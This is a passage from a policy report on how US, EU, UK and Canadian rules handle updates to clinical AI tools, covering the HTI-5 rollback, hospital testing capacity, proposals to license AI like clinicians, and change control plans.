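In October 2026, ONC finalized the HTI-5 rule, which removes both requirements. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the rule also ends certification audits of how developers monitor drift. The government estimates that the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, will save $1.55 billion.

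ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first point is fair, but Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters said the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. The FDA argument is weak for exempt tools, because the FDA doesn't review them. The main federal protection left for these tools is the nondiscrimination rule, which covers bias against groups of patients, not whether a note contains the right drug.

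The rollback matters less for many language-model tools than for sepsis alerts. The old requirement applied to predictive tools inside certified software, so it probably never covered a chatbot or note-writing tool that a clinic bought separately. The 31 attributes are still a good list of questions, and Nonalgorithmic suggests putting them in the purchase contract and asking them again at every model update. Clinics will probably have more tools to ask about, because ONC says in the new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it hopes to encourage products that use Model Context Protocol, a standard way of supplying data to language models.

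The main voluntary standard comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. They published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025, and CHAI (2025) called it the first installment of their joint work. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) counts seven elements:

- policies and governance
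- privacy and openness with patients
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

An update procedure fits mainly under quality monitoring, but the guidance doesn't include a test set or an acceptable error rate. In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI, which HIT Consultant (2026) describes as the first of its kind for US health care organizations. A certificate may show that a hospital has a process for updates, but it doesn't show that a particular update is safe.

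State laws mostly concern disclosure and human review. Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates since September 2025. A broader Texas law from January 2026 requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions since August 2025, and therapists there need a patient's written consent to have AI record or transcribe a session.

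None of these laws requires a clinic to retest a tool after an update, but an update can make one of them apply. If a new version of a messaging tool starts sending replies without a clinician's review, a California clinic needs the disclaimer. A clinic also needs to check its state's recording laws before it builds a test set from real visits, since California and several other states generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded.

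### Whether hospitals can do the work

The best national figures on local testing concern predictive AI. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used a survey that about half of US hospitals answered. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024:

| Type of evaluation | Any models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
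| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that evaluated most of their predictive models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023. However, a hospital could answer yes after a single check years ago, and the survey didn't ask about retesting after an update. For each kind of evaluation, between 15% and 21% of hospitals didn't know whether they had done it. Predictive AI is also easier to test than tools that write notes. A hospital can see whether patients with high readmission scores came back, but to find an omission in a note, someone has to compare the note with the visit.

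The academic system that gave its note-writing tool to 2,400 clinicians tracked how often they used it, how much technical support they needed and what they thought of it. Those measures make sense for a launch, but a tool could do well on all three and still sometimes record the wrong drug.

Hospitals' capacity to oversee AI tools is uneven. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to test their models locally. About two-thirds of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and 41% made IT staff responsible. Most named more than one group, which may mean that oversight is thorough or that no one is clearly responsible for reading the vendor's update notices. The survey didn't cover physicians' practices,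 where capacity is presumably lower.

Little has been published on what local testing costs. In the worked example, two reviewers need a combined 50 hours for 150 visits if each spends ten minutes per visit comparing two notes with a transcript. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $7,500 per update, or about $190 for each of the 40 clinicians. A large practice can probably afford this once or twice a year. A solo physician would spend more than half a working week on the same test, but the scripted version would take a little over three hours.

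Clinics may find it easier to recruit willing reviewers than to pay them. In the AMA survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted about AI in their practice or to be responsible for it. But 27% had received no AI training, so some would need help before they could grade its output.

### Repeating the same tests everywhere

If testing an update takes 50 hours and 1,000 practices each do it, the total is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and most will find the same errors, which the vendor could have found once. This is a good argument for making the makers of generative AI devices responsible for evaluating them, as Vaidya reports provider groups want. It applies at least as well to uncleared tools, whose vendors don't have to show the FDA any tests.

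A tool's performance depends on where it is used. For example, Epic's records software includes a sepsis alert, which the company had reported scoring 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found that it scored 0.63 at the University of Michigan and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The alert isn't a language model, and some of the gap may come from how each group defined sepsis. But a note-writing tool's performance can also vary, depending on microphones, accents, specialties, note templates and the drugs that local physicians prescribe.

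Much of the testing still doesn't need to be repeated at every clinic. A new model's tendency to guess at unclear drug names depends mainly on the model and its prompt, so one good test could measure it for everyone. But only the clinic, or one very like it, can find out whether the model understands its Haitian patients over a cheap microphone. The vendor should therefore run the large test, ideally with an outside group keeping the test cases, and give customers the number of errors of each type for the old and new versions. A clinic could then test perhaps 30 visits chosen to reflect what is unusual about its patients and equipment.

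This works only if vendors publish bad results as well as good ones. Large health systems can make access to both a condition of purchase, and could share their own findings with smaller clinics that use the same tool. Until then, a small clinic's best protection may be to wait a few weeks before accepting an update, if its contract allows, and to ask a larger customer whether the update caused problems.

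## Other ways to regulate a tool that keeps changing

A regulator of changing software must decide what to approve, who may change it afterward, what evidence a change needs and how anyone will learn if the changed tool fails. Under a change control plan, the FDA approves one version of a device and a list of planned changes, then relies largely on the manufacturer to test each change and notice any failure.

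Some alternatives would approve a role in a clinic instead of a product, or put more trust in the hospital that uses the tool. Others keep the device framework but move the point at which an outsider has to review a change.

### Licensing a tool like a clinician

Several groups of researchers want to regulate clinical AI roughly as states regulate doctors. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made one such proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026, for systems that work with little or no human supervision. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians:

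1. The tool takes all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, and human clinicians review its cases until it has seen a set number of patients.
3. It receives a license for a defined scope in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for instance, but not prescribe without a clinician.
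4. The license expires after a year or two unless the tool qualifies for renewal, and monitoring continues throughout.

A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department would run the system, funded by developer fees, and its certification would bind the states. Bergman's main argument is that only autonomous tools could make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because tools that help existing clinicians work faster are still limited by the number of clinicians.

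Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra had published a similar idea in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, with more detail on what happens after a tool is licensed. A hospital committee would decide which of its licensed functions a tool could perform there, much as it does for a surgeon's operations. The developer would rerun updated benchmarks every year. A board would investigate complaints and could require a patch, put the tool on probation or suspend it. It would also list disciplined models in a public database. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a tool with a restricted license, and liability would move to the developer as the tool was allowed to act more independently. Penn LDI reproduces their comparison of human and AI licensing.

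Patel, a regulatory director at Google, and Blumenthal, of Harvard's school of public health, published their version in *JAMA Health Forum*. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they also want exams, supervised practice and recertification, but call the result "an oversight mechanism" rather than a regulatory scheme. The FDA could run it, or a public-private national board could certify and decertify tools. The board's membership would matter a good deal because Google sells foundation models.

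Freyer and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology treat clinician-style regulation as the long-term option. According to *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*, EKFZ for Digital Health's summary of their 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, regulators could start by extending enforcement discretion or classifying some medical software as non-devices. In the medium term, the researchers favor voluntary alternative pathways. A manufacturer would accept continuous oversight based on real-world performance instead of a single approval before sale, and a regulator could return the product to the ordinary pathway if the manufacturer misbehaved. This is more practical than the licensing proposals in one respect, because the ordinary pathway already exists, while licensing needs a new institution before any tool can be examined.

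The FDA is considering roughly the first half of the idea. According to Eglovitch, the agency describes its approach in the discussion paper as "inspired, at a high level," by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Benchmarking would replace the exams, and clinical confirmation would partly replace supervised practice. But the manufacturer would still receive an ordinary marketing authorization, which doesn't expire, and Covington sees no sign that the agency wants a separate standard of evidence for generative devices. Periodic re-benchmarking would be close to recertification if a tool that failed had to leave the market, but the FDA hasn't proposed that.

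### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

Six months after a physician passes the licensing exams, the results are still decent evidence of what they know, even though they will have forgotten some things and learned others. But a language-model tool can keep its name and license while the manufacturer replaces the model that writes the answers, so the license may be based on tests of a different model.

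The license has to specify more than a product name, because otherwise the manufacturer could replace the tool that passed the exams with one that nobody has examined. But if the license covers only one configuration, each new model version needs new exams and perhaps a new period of supervision. The obvious compromise is to license one configuration and let the manufacturer make listed changes after repeating the exams, which is more or less a change control plan with an outside examiner.

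Licensing each configuration would be safest, but it may be too slow for rented models. In the GPT-5 timeline described earlier, the cleared tool had 222 days before its model shut down. Six months of supervised practice would have left about 40 of them. Annual benchmarks would be too infrequent, because a supplier may replace a model family every six to nine months. The developer could change the model in February and again in September, and the February version would never be tested. Repeating the benchmarks after each change would make more sense than running them on a fixed date.

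The exams are also weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Someone who can answer difficult questions about heart failure can almost certainly copy a blood glucose reading correctly, so medical boards don't check. Language models' abilities are much less even. GPT-4 got more than 80% of a set of licensing questions right in 2023, so if the pass mark were the human median, most current models would probably pass, including some that leave allergies out of summaries.

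Supervised practice is the more useful half of the proposal, but it takes clinicians' time. If the required number is 1,000 patients and a clinician spends ten minutes reviewing each case, the reviews would take about 167 hours, in a clinic that wants the tool because it doesn't have enough physicians. Remote reviewers could help. Bressman and colleagues would use designated health systems with AI expertise as "implementation centers", which would solve the staffing problem but test the tool on a different clinic's patients. Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health committee, supports the general idea but told Craven that expecting burned-out clinicians to audit every output isn't realistic.

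In some ways, a model is easier to regulate than a doctor. A medical board could test a model on 10,000 cases overnight and on the same 10,000 again a week later, which it couldn't do with a physician. A board can also suspend a tool in every clinic at once, which matters because the tool will have been making the same mistake in all of them. But every clinic then loses the tool on the same day, and some may have no other way to see the patients who relied on it.

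Discipline is harder to transfer from doctors to software. A suspended license threatens a doctor's livelihood, but only the company behind a tool can respond to such a threat. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) objects that no software holds a medical license or takes on a doctor's ethical duties, and adds that a disciplinary review needs reliable audit trails and preserved decision logs. The point about logs is the letter's strongest, because a board that can't establish which model version and prompt produced the bad advice can't tell whether the fault is still there. Either a licensing law or the FDA could require those records.

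### Whether the FDA may regulate a doctor's work

In the United States, the states license doctors, and the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Before the discussion paper came out, some panel members at the FDA's November 2024 advisory committee meeting on generative AI had already asked whether the agency should get involved at all, according to RAPS.

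Some advocates of state regulation want laws based on this doubt. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from an organization of mostly conservative state legislators, would make autonomous clinical AI a new class of health care provider, with state licenses and state-funded payment. It describes such AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) also bases its case on state authority over medicine. It would distinguish informational from autonomous roles, and preventive from critical conditions. It also says regulators must not use the rules to protect human clinicians' incomes.

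Utah has gone furthest in practice. This year it began a partnership with the company Doctronic in which an autonomous AI system takes part in renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to a Penn LDI commentary on the pilot, the FDA had largely avoided the problem of general-purpose clinical AI, partly through its exemptions and partly because companies work hard to keep their products from being classed as devices.

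The case against FDA authority seems weak for most of these tools. The federal definition of a device depends on whether a product is intended to diagnose or treat disease, and makes no exception for work that a doctor could do. Doctors adjust insulin doses, and the FDA has cleared several products that do the same. A state can require its own license, but calling a product a "service" doesn't take it out of the federal definition. Federal law also protects a practitioner's freedom to prescribe or use legally marketed devices, but it would be a stretch to apply that protection to the tool itself.

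The FDA has less authority over some of what licensing would add. It can review a device and limit it to prescription use, but it doesn't normally decide how many cases a supervising physician must check, or whether the physician or the developer pays when a patient is hurt. The agency may also have made its position harder to defend by using terms from medical credentialing. If it says it is examining a tool's clinical competency, a state medical board can reasonably ask why that isn't the board's job. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has a related worry, that the FDA's risk grid could become an unofficial classification system alongside the one in the statute.

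Congress could settle much of this. Senate appropriators asked the FDA last year to assess whether it has the legal tools it needs for clinical AI (RealClearHealth, *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, 2026). Bergman wants federal certification to override conflicting state rules, but only if Congress passes a real standard, and he notes that an executive order alone can't override state law. Congress has already dropped two attempts to block state AI laws, including a 10-year moratorium (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

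Doctors' organizations may resist any license. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted for the American Medical Association's annual meeting, calls for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". Physicians have a financial interest in that outcome, as Cicero's bill implies, but they also have to deal with the patients whom a bad tool has misdirected.

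### Separate rules for hospital-built models

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, would base the rules on who builds the tool. He argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should write specific rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, rather than putting them through the process for commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts interviewed for the article support the plan.

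There is a good case for hospitals building their own tools. A hospital that does so knows when the prompt changed and which patients came back sick, so it can connect the two without an agreement with a manufacturer. It can also test an update on its own patients, who are the people the update will affect.

The case for lighter rules is weaker if the hospital builds its tool on a rented model, since the supplier can change a filter or retire a version just as it can for a manufacturer. A hospital that has spent two years on a tool may also be reluctant to report that it doesn't work. Few hospitals could use the new route anyway. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for surgical managers, describes an article by law professors who expect large academic centers to be better able to validate AI tools than small community hospitals. A small hospital would probably want to borrow a tool from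 a large one. The main argument for lighter rules, that the builder sees the patients, would then no longer apply.

The European Union already has something similar. Under Article 5(5) of its medical device regulation, a hospital may make and use its own devices without the usual certification if it runs a suitable quality system, justifies why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, and reviews experience from clinical use. The hospital must also publish a declaration about the device and may not transfer it to another legal entity. The condition about equivalent products could be awkward for language-model tools, because a hospital might build a discharge-summary tool and find six commercial ones on sale six months later.

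### The European Union

The EU and the United States differ in which software they regulate as medical devices. Rule 11 of the EU's device regulation covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is normally at least Class IIa, the lower of the two middle classes, and is classed higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A tool that gives a physician a ranked list of diagnoses can be exempt from device regulation in the United States if the physician can check the basis for the ranking. In the EU, it would probably need a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that a government has designated to assess devices.

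The rules for changes then depend on the class. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. For most others, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices, and its contract with that body covers changes to an approved design. The regulation uses the phrase "significant changes" mainly for older products with certificates under the previous rules, which can stay on sale during a transition period only if their design and intended purpose don't change significantly. Their manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to keep using an old language model, if the supplier still offers it.

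The EU's AI Act adds a rule that resembles a change control plan. A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider fixed at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. This exclusion is written for systems that keep learning after release, so a tool that swaps one finished model for another doesn't obviously qualify. The Act's general definition of substantial modification may help, because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The manufacturer would still have to describe a model that might not exist yet, which is the same difficulty it faces with the FDA.

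Medical devices don't have to follow these provisions yet. The provisions were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to a year. In December it also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's high-risk requirements and leaving them mainly to the device regulation. Under that proposal, Article 43(4) in its present form might never apply to medical devices.

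One part of the Act already applies to model suppliers. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to give businesses that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. For a manufacturer that has to design its own tests, this is a better starting point than the FDA's master file, which would be voluntary and confidential, and which the manufacturer might never see. But the European duty doesn't guarantee notice before a filter changes.

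The Act would also make hospitals partly responsible for finding failures. *Who moved my scan?* notes that the Act requires "deployers", the organizations that use a high-risk system, to oversee it, but argues that hospitals need clarification on how to do this. The device regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 to report a death, compared with the FDA's usual 30, but the shorter deadlines help only if someone has connected the injury to the software.

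European patients seem to get AI devices sooner than American patients. The *RealClearHealth* article, by two physicians with ties to the radiology company Harrison.ai, cites a review in which 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were available in the EU and 8% in the United States. Harrison's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorized for only five in the US. The article argues that American rules are too slow. The FDA rejected the company's petition for an alternative pathway. The figures show a large gap in availability, but not how many of the other 119 findings help patients. A product can also reach Europe first simply because its maker is based there.

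### The United Kingdom and Canada

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles for change control plans in October 2023. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the product. The principles aren't binding, and people could easily disagree about whether a plan that allows a new language model is "focused and bounded".

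Health Canada's February 2025 guidance for machine-learning devices sets out a procedure similar to the American one, with the same three-part change control plan. A significant change to a higher-risk device requires a license amendment unless the plan lists it. Canadian hospitals must report serious device incidents to Health Canada, while American hospitals send reports of serious injuries to the manufacturer.

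British rules differ more in what counts as a device. In 2025, NHS England advised health services that note-writing tools are likely to be medical devices if they use generative AI to summarize a consultation. In the United States, most of these tools count as clerical software and aren't regulated as devices. But British manufacturers can certify products in the lowest risk class themselves, so device status doesn't necessarily mean that anyone outside the company has tested an update.

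The MHRA also runs a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, where it works with companies on products that the rules don't fit well. Its pilot included Philips software that drafts the concluding part of a radiology report and a tool from AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Both are useful test cases because their output can be checked: a radiologist can compare a drafted conclusion with the rest of the report, and a clinician can compare an answer with the guideline. German authorities did something similar with two start-ups and used the results to write a guide for the whole industry, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in medical devices*. The University of California's health system asked the US government for sandboxes in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (February 2026).

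A regulator can use a sandbox to find problems in its rules before rewriting them, but sandboxes can't be the normal route for updates. Freyer and colleagues point out that they take too much of the regulator's time to work on a large scale, and a manufacturer that has 60 days to replace a retired model can't wait for the next round of applications.

Neither Britain nor the United States has finished its framework for regulating generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from the two countries discussed their plans at a conference in Boston in October 2026. Britain's MHRA had set up a national commission on AI in health care a year earlier to advise it on new rules.

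### The same model update under different rules

| Design | What gets approval | Who may change the tool | Evidence for a new model version | Who is likely to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change control plan (US, Canada) | One version of a device and a list of changes | Manufacturer, within the list | The tests in the plan | Manufacturer; sometimes a hospital |
| Clinician-style license | A scope of practice | Developer, subject to the terms of the license | Repeat exams, perhaps more supervised practice | Supervising clinicians, hospital committee or licensing board |
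| EU device regulation | The device or its quality system, depending on class | Manufacturer, with outside approval for some changes | The manufacturer's tests, plus outside review if the change is big enough | Manufacturer |
| EU rule for hospital-made devices | No outside approval of the device | Hospital | The hospital's own tests | Hospital |
| US decision support exemption | Nothing | Manufacturer | None that the FDA requires | Whoever happens to check |

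The regulatory designs that require approval all state limits in advance, whether as a scope of practice, an intended use or a list of planned changes. Each needs tests to find out whether the changed tool stays within those limits. If the supplier changes the tool without giving notice, none of these designs works unless somebody is checking the live service.

These approaches differ most in how they would treat an advisory tool. Suppose the manufacturer of the tool that gives physicians a ranked list of diagnoses moves to a new version of the same model. If the tool is exempt in the United States, the manufacturer can make the change at any time. In the EU, it may have to ask its notified body first. Under a license that covers one configuration, the tool would have to retake its exams, and perhaps repeat supervised practice, even if the new version was better at everything.

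The four jurisdictions differ less on a patient-facing insulin tool, because all of them would treat it as a device. An American or Canadian manufacturer with a suitable plan could run the agreed tests and release the new version. A European manufacturer might be able to do the same if its notified body had reviewed the change protocol in advance, but the device regulation doesn't give it a general right to skip approval for planned changes.

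Adding outside review raises costs, whichever body does it. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's move toward regulating the whole life of an AI product already concentrates the market among well-funded vendors. Licensing would probably concentrate it further, since each tool would need examiners, supervisors and regular renewal. The added cost and concentration may be acceptable for a tool that replaces a doctor, but they seem excessive for one that drafts a note for a doctor to correct.

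A manufacturer that sells in several countries has to follow each country's timetable at the same time. Suppose a supplier gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model behind the diagnosis tool. The manufacturer spends 40 days testing a successor, releases it to its American customers under the exemption, and sends the results to its notified body in Germany, which takes three months to review them. On day 61, American clinics are using a version that no regulator has reviewed, while German clinics have no tool because the review is still under way.
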